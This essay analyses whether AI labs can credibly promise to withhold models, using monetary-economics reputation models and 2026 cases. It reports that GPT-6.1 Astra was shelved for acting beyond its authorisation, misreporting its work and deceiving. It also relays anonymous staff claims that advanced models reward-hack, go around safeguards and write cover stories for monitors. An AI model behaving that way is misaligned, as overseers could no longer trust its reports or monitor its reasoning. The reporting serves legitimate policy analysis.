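# How an AI lab can make a promise to withhold a model believable

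## What withholding a model means, and what labs have done so far

An AI lab withholds a model when it has trained the model but keeps it from general release, meaning access open to any member of the public or any paying customer. The lab's staff and a few approved outside organisations may still use it. At the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold such models, and both have at times told the public that a particular model will not be released, or not yet. A lab can easily reverse such a statement because it still has the model. A rival's launch or a change of managers may later make release look far more attractive. The credibility of a promise to withhold a model is the probability, as informed outsiders estimate it, that the lab will keep the promise. The term comes from monetary economics, which since 1977 has studied governments that promise low inflation and later gain by breaking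 that promise.

A model is a very large mathematical formula that takes in text, images or computer code and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, a huge collection of numbers set during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes two stages of training. Pretraining runs the formula over a mix of internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. Post-training then shapes the result into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Training takes enormous computing power, but copying the trained model takes almost none because the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable computers can run the model.

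Customers of a lab like Anthropic normally never have access to that file. They type into a website or connect their own software to the lab's servers, where the lab runs the model and sends back only the output. The lab can monitor this traffic, block part of it and cut a customer off.

One training effort also produces more than one model. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and for some tests it uses a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards. A promise about "the model" can leave unclear which version it covers, and this ambiguity mattered in 2026.

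### From secrecy to open weights

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In this scheme, research takes place in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what the model can reach. A model that never leaves them is about as secret as a working model can be. "External deployment" is too broad a category for judging a promise, because it could cover both access for a dozen vetted partners and a file that anyone can download. Internal use, restricted access and general release with safeguards fall between full secrecy and open weights.

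Internal use means that the lab's staff work with the model. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. The company first held a 24-hour alignment review to check whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had held such a review before widespread internal use. A later model has remained internal. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which the model carries out many-step tasks by itself. Anthropic had no current plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. A lab can therefore keep a model internal for ordinary reasons,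 without promising to withhold it. Withholding a model from the public means giving up sales, but the lab can still use the model in its own research, and that internal use can still cause harm.

With restricted access, the lab lets outside organisations that it has approved use the model. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and limited them to cybersecurity work. The partners included Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Blaze. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By late November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply through verification schemes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out, and the listed prices were $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of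 output (a token is a word or piece of a word). Access still counts as restricted whether a lab approves ten organisations or ten thousand, so a lab could greatly expand access without ever announcing a release.

General release with safeguards makes a model available to everyone but filters what they can use it for. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the clearest example. Classifiers, which are smaller programs trained to recognise certain kinds of request, check what users ask. If a request touches on risky parts of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted partners, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the underlying model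 is the same. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share an underlying model. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards step in. A lab that releases a model this way withholds only some uses of it, and even that depends on the filters working, because a user who gets round the classifiers has something close to what the vetted partners have.

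The last step is to publish the weights for download. The filters on the lab's servers then protect nothing, because users run the model on their own machines and can retrain it to behave differently. The lab can't take the weights back, though it can withdraw every other kind of access. In 2026, for example, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time under US export controls, and restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs that keep their weights closed stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those that don't. The warning may still be right, but a lab can have a commercial interest in restraint as well as in release.

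### Who has to believe the promise

Rival labs have the most immediate use for the answer. If a lab believes its competitor will hold a model back, it can test its own for longer, but if it expects a release next month, it has a reason to hurry. Executives fear that restraint means losing the lead, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example of why. After a dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But rivals sometimes copy each other's caution. After Mythos Preview, OpenAI prepared a similar model for only a small set of companies, a source familiar with the plans told Axios.

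Even a rival that believes a model won't be released may not slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its own policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, at about the same time, held that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that without an internal pause, Anthropic would most likely be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A competitor that thinks this way could believe that Model 2 will never go on sale and still see no reason to slow down, because it worries about the research that Model 2 speeds up inside Anthropic.

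If a government believed the promise, it could leave the decision to the lab and use the time to repair its own systems. Otherwise, it would want a say before release, through law or pressure. The Trump administration has already applied such pressure by asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The export controls on Mythos 5 went further than a request.

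Customers mostly need to know when the model will be released. A company that expects a much stronger model within weeks may put off a contract or a software project, whereas one that believes the model will stay inside the lab for a year buys what is on sale now. Many organisations also need to protect themselves, whether or not they buy anything from the lab. If a withheld model can find flaws in widely used software, everybody who runs that software has until the model is released, or a rival produces an equivalent, to fix them. Organisations that believe a promise that later fails are worse off than if they had never heard it, because they will have put off repairs they needed.

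If a lab really keeps its best model off the market, investors would subtract that model's sales from their revenue forecasts, though they might add something back for avoiding the lawsuits or bans that an early release could have brought. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. A promise to withhold a model helps reassure governments but may worry investors, and the lab cannot address the two separately because each hears what the other is told.

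Voters and users who trust labs to hold back dangerous models have less reason to demand laws that force them to. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model but were not prepared to rely on such decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release, but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries. They objected that nobody outside OpenAI could determine how it had made the decision. Neither accused the company of bad faith, but their objection would apply even if its promise were sincere.

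### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model far less capable than later ones. The company warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. The Blaze, citing Wired's reporting at the time, says OpenAI called the model too risky to release to the general public. OpenAI released a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, which ended the withholding after nine months. Releasing a model then meant publishing its weights, so OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases.

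On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable system whose existence had been revealed by a data leak in March. In testing, it could find previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help defenders if they got it first, but would also help attackers if everyone had it. It gave the model to its Glasswing partners and said it did not plan a general release, in wording that later became important.

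Anthropic chose to withhold the model, although its safety framework did not require it to. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as voluntary. In a footnote to the system card, the company says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

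The rest of the card helps explain how a model could pass and still be too dangerous to release, since the four dangers Anthropic assessed for Mythos Preview did not include cyberattacks, the main reason for keeping the model back. Anthropic had moved to a third version of the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied each model to an "AI Safety Level" with matching protections. The new one puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports, and requires it to explain in writing how any significantly more capable model changes that judgement. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low even if it were to release the model generally. It rated the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions as very low, though higher than for earlier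 models. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the policy's threshold for AI speeding up research to a dangerous degree, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

Outsiders can take this as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company gave up revenue that its policy would have let it earn. But since no rule required the decision, none prevents the company from reversing it.

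By contrast, a written rule did apply to OpenAI's Astra. On 1 September 2026 the company concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats stronger safeguards as a requirement that followed from this. Two days later OpenAI began a phased release of the model as GPT-6 Astra, to businesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, so the company could change even this rule.

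Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with the filters described above. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had tested the classifiers extensively against attempts to trick them, and expected at least 95% of sessions to run without a hand-off to the weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

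The safety explanation deserves some weight, because Anthropic said when it first presented the Mythos class that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, and by its own account it then built them. The commercial explanation fits the dates equally well, and both could be true. Outsiders had little evidence for deciding between them, because Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient, although external testers had taken part in the work. If the April announcement meant only that Anthropic would keep that one model from general release, it had still kept its word in June, but if it meant keeping that level of ability off the open market, the restraint had ended by June.

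OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for a different reason. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (it did things nobody had asked for) and that it also fell short in how it reported its work to the user, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw a high level of deception in the model.

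The worry with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview was what people would do with the model, which a lab can partly address by choosing who gets access. Choosing users does not help when the problem is the model's own behavior, since a trustworthy user gets the same misleading report as anyone else. Jain accordingly spoke of safety inside the company as well as at release. OpenAI's announcement was also hardly a promise. The company cancelled one planned launch, and reports at the time included neither a new date nor any indication of whether the model could ever meet the standard. IANS notes that OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, so customers lost an update but kept a very strong model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if withholding a model left it with nothing new to sell.

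### The debate of November 2026

By the autumn, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to withhold whole generations of models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to keep new frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use only. Others think the companies should stop training new ones altogether, and others expect to find a technical fix.

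This has two causes. First, labs improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, sometimes by going around a safeguard. Second, labs have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. If so, the tests a lab would use to decide whether to release a model have become less reliable just as more depends on them.

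Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. That would blur the line between internal use and restricted access, so a lab that promises to keep a model "internal only" would have to specify whether such products count as internal use.

The sources are anonymous, and they describe an ongoing argument in which neither company has reached a decision. But employees with direct knowledge of what release would mean told Mills they fear their own executives will choose profits over safety. Few people are better placed to judge whether a lab would keep a promise to withhold a model, and these employees were not sure.

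A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed the idea that withholding solves the problem, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." On this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. Anthropic added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to allow for more security. Neither company named a model it would withhold or said how long it would do so.

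## Why outsiders have reason to doubt the promise

The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 doubted their executives' priorities, but there is reason for doubt even when the priorities are good. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that shares its citizens' aims and knows the effects of its actions will often announce the best plan available and later prefer a different one, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. The plan stops being best for the planner once others have acted on it, which economists call time inconsistency.

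The plainest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built there, because protecting houses from floods is expensive. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and prospective builders know this. So people build houses, the army's engineers build the dams, and the government gets the outcome it wanted to avoid, although it made a sensible choice at every stage. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

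Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a patent gives people a reason to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, points out that a government choosing afresh would cancel all existing patents, "once and for all", and go on issuing new ones. Inventors would then expect the new patents to be cancelled too.

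Policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, as Kydland and Prescott put it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, sets out the argument using only two dates. On the earlier date, households and firms make decisions that depend on the policy they expect on the later one. By the later date, the government can no longer influence those decisions, so it stops taking them into account and picks a different policy from the one it announced. Because households and firms can foresee this, they don't believe the announcement.

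A policymaker who can choose afresh at each date has what economists call discretion. Barro describes discretion as promising only to do whatever will best serve one's aims when the time comes, and remarks that such promises are easy to enforce. A lab that says it will withhold a model for as long as it thinks this is right makes this kind of promise. The lab can hardly break the promise, and outsiders learn very little from it about when the model will be released.

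### Whether a lab is in the same position

*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) reduces the problem to two conditions. People's decisions today must depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later, and those decisions must affect others. If they didn't affect others, people acting in their own interest would already be doing what was best for everybody, and a benevolent government would gain nothing by misleading them.

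A promise to withhold a model clearly has the first ingredient, since rivals, governments and the owners of vulnerable software all plan around the date they expect a release. The evidence on rivals, who matter most here, is still thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simulated race based their choices partly on their opponent's past behaviour. But a lab that makes a promise has no record of keeping it for rivals to respond to until some time has passed. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have built a mathematical model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one firm commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, provided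 the commitment is convincing.

A lab that slows down lowers a risk that everyone shares, much as a company that repairs its software protects its customers along with itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. Gan took several of the inputs from another group's worked example and calls the numbers illustrative, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. He also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would under a common rule.

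The fit is poorer for customers. A firm that buys today's model because it expects no better one this year mostly affects its own budget. The lab may still want customers to believe the promise, because that keeps current sales up, but this is an ordinary conflict of interest between seller and buyer. Stokey notes that a selfish government would have the same incentive to mislead, but that this would surprise nobody.

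The lab's promise is fragile because belief in it can raise the reward for breaking it. If rivals relax because they expect no release, they take longer to catch up, and a lab that then releases has the market to itself for longer. If legislators drop a bill because the lab seems trustworthy, no law will prevent a later release. But releasing the model does less harm once the owners of important systems have fixed the flaws it could find, and insisting on the original promise may then serve no purpose. A promise to withhold a model therefore needs some account of when it ends, unlike a promise of low inflation.

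### Barro and Gordon's inflation game

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use a simple game between a government and the public to study how far reputation can hold a policymaker to a promise. Each period, people set wages, savings and loans based on the inflation they expect, and the government then chooses actual inflation. Inflation above what people expected can raise employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of the government's debt. With about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, they calculate, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. But inflation also does harm, whether or not people expected it.

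Write π for actual inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation. The government's cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. The government wants z to be as low as possible, and a negative z is a gain.

Under discretion, the government takes expected inflation, πᵉ, as given, because people have already formed their expectations. An extra point of inflation adds aπ to the cost and subtracts b from it, so the government raises inflation until these are equal, at π = b/a. People can do this calculation too, so they expect b/a. The surprise is zero, and the cost is b²/(2a).

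Suppose instead that a rule binds the government to a particular inflation rate and everyone knows it. Expected and actual inflation are then always equal, so the surprise term is zero. The best rate to set is zero, which makes the government's loss zero as well.

The government cheats if it chooses inflation of b/a when people trust the rule and expect zero. Its cost is then b²/(2a) − b²/a = −b²/(2a), which is lower than under the rule. The table also gives figures for a = 1 and b = 10, with inflation in per cent.

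| Outcome | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost | Cost if a = 1, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a trusted rule | 0 | b/a (10%) | −b²/(2a) | −50 |
| Rule kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | b/a (10%) | b/a (10%) | b²/(2a) | 50 |

The government would most like the outcome in the top row, but it can only get there by fooling people who understand its motives. If it tries, it ends up in the bottom row, with high inflation and no benefit.

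Barro and Gordon call the gain from cheating "temptation" and the future loss that cheating brings "enforcement". For a rule of zero inflation, temptation is b²/(2a), or 50 in the example. They assume that after a breach people expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the government again, so the government loses b²/(2a) one period later. Valued today, that loss is q times b²/(2a), where the discount factor q is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for a less patient government. With q = 0.9, enforcement is 45. Because q is below 1, enforcement is always smaller than temptation, so one period of lost trust cannot sustain a promise of zero inflation.

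A less ambitious promise can survive. If the rule allows some inflation π, cheating gains the government less, because it is already part of the way to b/a. The temptation becomes (a/2)(b/a − π)², and the enforcement becomes q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), so the lowest inflation rate that reputation can sustain is

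π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q = 0.9 this is 0.1/1.9, or about 5% of the discretionary rate, so people in the example would believe a promise of roughly 0.5% inflation. With q = 0.5 it is a third of the discretionary rate, or 3.3% inflation. A patient government can therefore make a believable promise of nearly ideal inflation, while an impatient one has to promise something much closer to what it would do anyway.

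These results depend on how long the public stays distrustful. If distrust lasts two periods, the enforcement of a zero-inflation rule is (q + q²) times b²/(2a), which exceeds the temptation whenever q is above about 0.62. If trust never returns, any q above one half is enough. Barro and Gordon admit that they can't satisfactorily say which length of punishment will prevail. They add that very long punishments may be unwise because people who can't fully tell a breach from bad luck will sometimes punish a government that kept its word. A lab would be in that position if thieves stole its model and published it.

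### The condition for a lab

A lab deciding whether to keep its promise can make the same comparison in money. Let G be the temptation, meaning everything the lab gains by breaking the promise at that moment. Let R be the reputation it would lose, valued today, so that the lab's patience is already part of the figure. B is the value of any bond, something the lab has agreed to forfeit if it breaks the promise. The lab loses R and B only if outsiders notice the breach and attribute it to the lab, which happens with probability p. Enforcement is then p(R + B), and outsiders can believe the promise when

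p(R + B) ≥ G

In an invented example that later sections develop, a lab has promised to withhold its best model. A general release would earn it $300 million a month for the six months until rivals catch up, so G is $1.8 billion. If the world concluded that the lab had broken its word, lost customers, staff and goodwill would cost it $1 billion. The chance of that conclusion is 0.8, and there is no bond. Enforcement is therefore 0.8 × $1 billion = $0.8 billion, which is $1 billion less than G. Outsiders who know these figures should expect a release.

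The six months are a guess, but a reasonable one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Leads between labs in the same country could well be shorter. If rivals needed only two months to catch up, G would be $0.6 billion, and concern for its reputation would be enough to make the lab keep its promise. If rivals believed the promise, relaxed, and took nine months, G would rise to $2.7 billion and the shortfall would almost double.

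Everyone would notice a general release, but p is still below 1 because people also have to agree that the release broke the promise. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, BNN Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). TechSpot's headline began *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) and went on to say that the company was keeping Mythos restricted. Readers of the two could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had released the model it was holding back. A lab that expects this sort of confusion has less to fear from breaking its promise. Clearer wording and closer watching would both raise p, but in the example, enforcement would reach only $1 billion even if p were 1.

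G, the lab's gain from breaking its promise, need not be profit. Managers who care about safety may come to believe that releasing the model would pay for safety research, or that customers will otherwise turn to a more careless rival, and they will count those benefits as part of G. They will also subtract any harm they expect the release to do. Good intentions therefore change the size of G, and sometimes its sign. Outsiders can't rely on the estimate staying the same, because the lab makes it internally and repeats it every month.

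The temptation to break a promise also varies over time. Barro and Gordon extend their game to let b, the benefit of surprise, change from period to period. It is highest in emergencies such as wars, when governments badly need money. A rule is credible only if enforcement matches the temptation in every situation that may come up. A lab might face its strongest temptation after a failed funding round or a rival's launch. If everyone can foresee that the lab would break its promise then, the promise can be worthless even if the lab would keep it in an average month.

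A lab can also make a less ambitious promise, like the less ambitious inflation rule. Suppose the lab in the example sells the model to everyone with filters on its dangerous uses, earns $200 million a month, and promises only to keep the filters in place. Removing them would add $100 million a month, or $0.6 billion over six months. The lab would probably lose less reputation by breaking this smaller promise, but even if R fell to $0.8 billion, enforcement would be $0.64 billion, which is more than the gain from removing the filters, so the promise would hold. The filters might not give enough protection, but outsiders may still be safer than if the lab made a stricter promise and broke it.

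### What a clean record proves

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the policymaker's type. In practice, outsiders are unsure whether a lab is committed, meaning it would keep its word almost whatever the consequences, or opportunistic, meaning it keeps its word only while doing so benefits it. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, added this uncertainty to the inflation game, using methods developed by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In such games, a policymaker's reputation is the probability the public assigns to its being committed. Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, summarises the central result that this uncertainty can give a government reason to keep inflation at zero for most of the game without any formal commitment.

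An opportunist behaves well to hide its type. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, analyses this with the same cost function as before and a policymaker whose time in power has a known end. While the end is far enough away, the opportunist always imitates the committed type. The public learns nothing from seeing zero inflation, since both types would have produced it, and reputation stays where it began. Later the opportunist starts to cheat with some probability in each period. Zero inflation is then evidence of commitment, and reputation rises with every period in which the policymaker delivers it. In the last period, an opportunist who has not yet cheated does so for certain, because reputation has no further use.

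In the middle stretch, reputation rises but the risk of a breach does not fall, because an opportunist has less and less reason to wait. Suppose the policymaker barely discounts the future and, with three periods left, the public sees a 1/8 chance that the policymaker is the committed type. An opportunist then cheats with probability 4/7, so the chance of a breach is 7/8 × 4/7, or one half. If there is no breach, the usual rule for updating probabilities raises the reputation to 1/4. An opportunist now cheats with probability 2/3, so the chance of a breach is 3/4 × 2/3, again one half. After another period without a breach, reputation reaches 1/2, but an opportunist is certain to cheat in the last period, so the chance of a breach is still one half. Barro calls the result discouraging for anyone who hopes that reputation will lower people's expectations of inflation.

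In his model, the stakes are the same in every period, and the approaching end causes the breach. For a lab, the stakes change from model to model, and a large enough G can cause a breach just as a last period does. Suppose outsiders give the invented lab, with its enforcement of $0.8 billion, a 30% chance of being committed. It has promised to withhold three models, each worth at most $0.5 billion to release, and has kept its word each time. An opportunist would have done the same, so the outsiders' estimate should still be 30%. If the next model is worth $1.8 billion, a committed lab will withhold it and an opportunist will release it, so the credibility of the promise is 30%, despite a perfect record. If the lab does withhold that model, outsiders who know the figures will have strong evidence that it is committed.

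They should therefore look at how tempting release was each time a lab held back. By that measure, Anthropic's nine weeks without a Mythos-class model on general sale count for more than OpenAI's cancelled update to GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders rarely know G, and a lab that wants a good reputation has an incentive to exaggerate each sacrifice.

A lab's record is also evidence only about the people who made it. Investors or a board can replace the lab's managers at short notice, and outsiders then have to start judging again. Stokey analyses a similar problem, in which a government changes at random between far-sighted and short-sighted. The possibility of a short-sighted government affects how the public behaves, which makes a far-sighted government's task harder. She finds that if a short-sighted government is likely enough, a simple rule that is hard to change can do better than leaving each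 government free to choose.

These doubts are hardest on a lab that really is committed. It keeps giving up everything it would gain by releasing the model, while rivals who can't tell it from an opportunist go on racing. Barro's committed policymaker has the same problem. It delivers lower inflation than people expect, which may cause a recession, and still can't bring their expectations down. A committed lab would gain from making a commitment that an opportunist would refuse to make.

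### Where a lab differs from a central bank

A lab's promises are in one respect easier to believe than a government's, because a lab is a private company. Courts can't reliably hold a government to its word, since the government can change the law. Barro mentions the Gold Standard Act, which in 1933 failed to protect Americans who held gold or had written contracts in it. Companies routinely bind themselves, and Barro observes that people in private business expect a contract and that pure discretion would be unusual. A lab therefore has means of commitment that Barro and Gordon's government lacked, and outsiders may ask why it hasn't used them if it relies on its reputation alone.

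Competition gives outsiders another reason to doubt the promise. A central bank has no rival in issuing its country's currency, whereas a lab's temptation to break its promise depends on what other labs do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. It also points to companies' existing financial commitments. The Information estimates that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. For a company with commitments that large, G may include its own survival. Labs that have fallen behind may be under the most pressure, since trailing players in the race experiment chose unsafe development more often.

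Rivals can also help enforce the promise. If they slowed down because of it, they can speed up again when the lab breaks it, much as the public expects higher inflation after policymakers break a promise to keep it low. But rivals have to see the breach first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a firm's internal capabilities as becoming visible to others only after a delay. Rivals would see a general release immediately, but they could take longer to notice wider internal use or a quietly growing list of partners. The longer a lab can profit before anyone reacts, the less the prospect of a reaction deters it.

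Barro and Gordon's results also depend on the game continuing. A central bank sets policy year after year, and the public can punish it next year for what it does now. A lab releases a given model only once, so people can punish it only by doubting its later promises about later models. That threat has force only if the lab expects to make such promises and to need people to believe them. If everyone knows which round is the last, cheating in that round can't be punished. Nobody then has a reason to behave in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end is less damaging. Barro and Gordon treat it as a lower discount factor, so a lab with q = 0.9 that sees only a 60% chance of another round behaves as if q were 0.54. In the inflation game, that would raise the lowest sustainable rate from 5% of the discretionary rate to about 30%.

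A government that breaks a promise to keep inflation low can bring inflation down again, though not without harm. Whether a lab can undo a breach depends on the kind of release. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide in June 2026 (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*), but no lab can recall published weights. The threat of punishment may deter a lab from publishing weights, but punishing the lab afterwards cannot undo the release. Outsiders therefore have reason to demand a much higher probability that the lab will keep its promise before they rely on it.

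The analogy is weakest when a lab expects a decisive lead. Reputation restrains people who will need the trust of others later. For a lab that believed its next model would put it permanently beyond competition, or would make its present customers and investors unimportant, R would be close to zero. In the inflation game this corresponds to q = 0, where the formula gives b/a, the outcome with no promise at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the same difficulty between states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it the power to do so. It considers costly signals, which change the penalty for breaking the promise, and what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking it difficult or impossible. A lab in that position could not rely on penalties that come after it has won, so it would have to give up something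 beforehand or give someone else partial control over the model's release.

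## Deciding whether to make a binding promise

A lab that binds itself gives up revenue and the freedom to change its mind, and it does so before it knows whether the promise will work. It should therefore ask what the promise would achieve if everybody believed it. Rivals might hurry less, and the owners of vulnerable systems would have time to repair them. People might also take the lab's later warnings more seriously.

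### Whether restraint calms a rival

A rival that believes the promise may relax, or it may see a chance to take the market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives payoffs for a race between two developers that show how either can happen. Each developer takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast. Both earn a small income along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. But a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its winnings.

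In most of their calculations, the race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000, the two developers share an income of 4 per step, and precautions cost 1 per step. The table shows a lab's average payoff per step at two levels of risk, calculated with their formulas.

| The lab | Its rival | Payoff to the lab if the risk of disaster is 60% | Payoff to the lab if the risk is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 51 | 51 |
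| Careful | Hasty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hasty | Careful | 61 | 38 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 31 | 19 |

If one lab convincingly binds itself to being careful, its rival will rush when the risk is below about 67% and be careful when it is above that. With a 60% risk, the rival gets 61 by rushing and 51 by being careful, so it rushes. The bound lab then gets 0.6, compared with the 31 it would have got by racing. With a 75% risk, the rival gets only 38 by rushing, so it is careful too, and each lab gets 51 instead of the 19 it would have got in a race.

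Even at 75%, the rival does better by being careful only if it thinks the lab is more than 59% likely to keep its word. The hypothetical lab in the previous section, whose promise was only 30% credible, would have held back and still faced a hasty rival.

"Disaster" in this game means that the hasty developer loses its winnings, so 75% is not the chance of a global catastrophe. The payoffs may also understate the value of restraint, because the careful lab gains nothing when its hasty rival fails, whereas real customers might come back. More seriously, no lab can tell a 60% risk from a 75% risk with today's tests, yet the same promise is ruinous at one of those levels and very valuable at the other.

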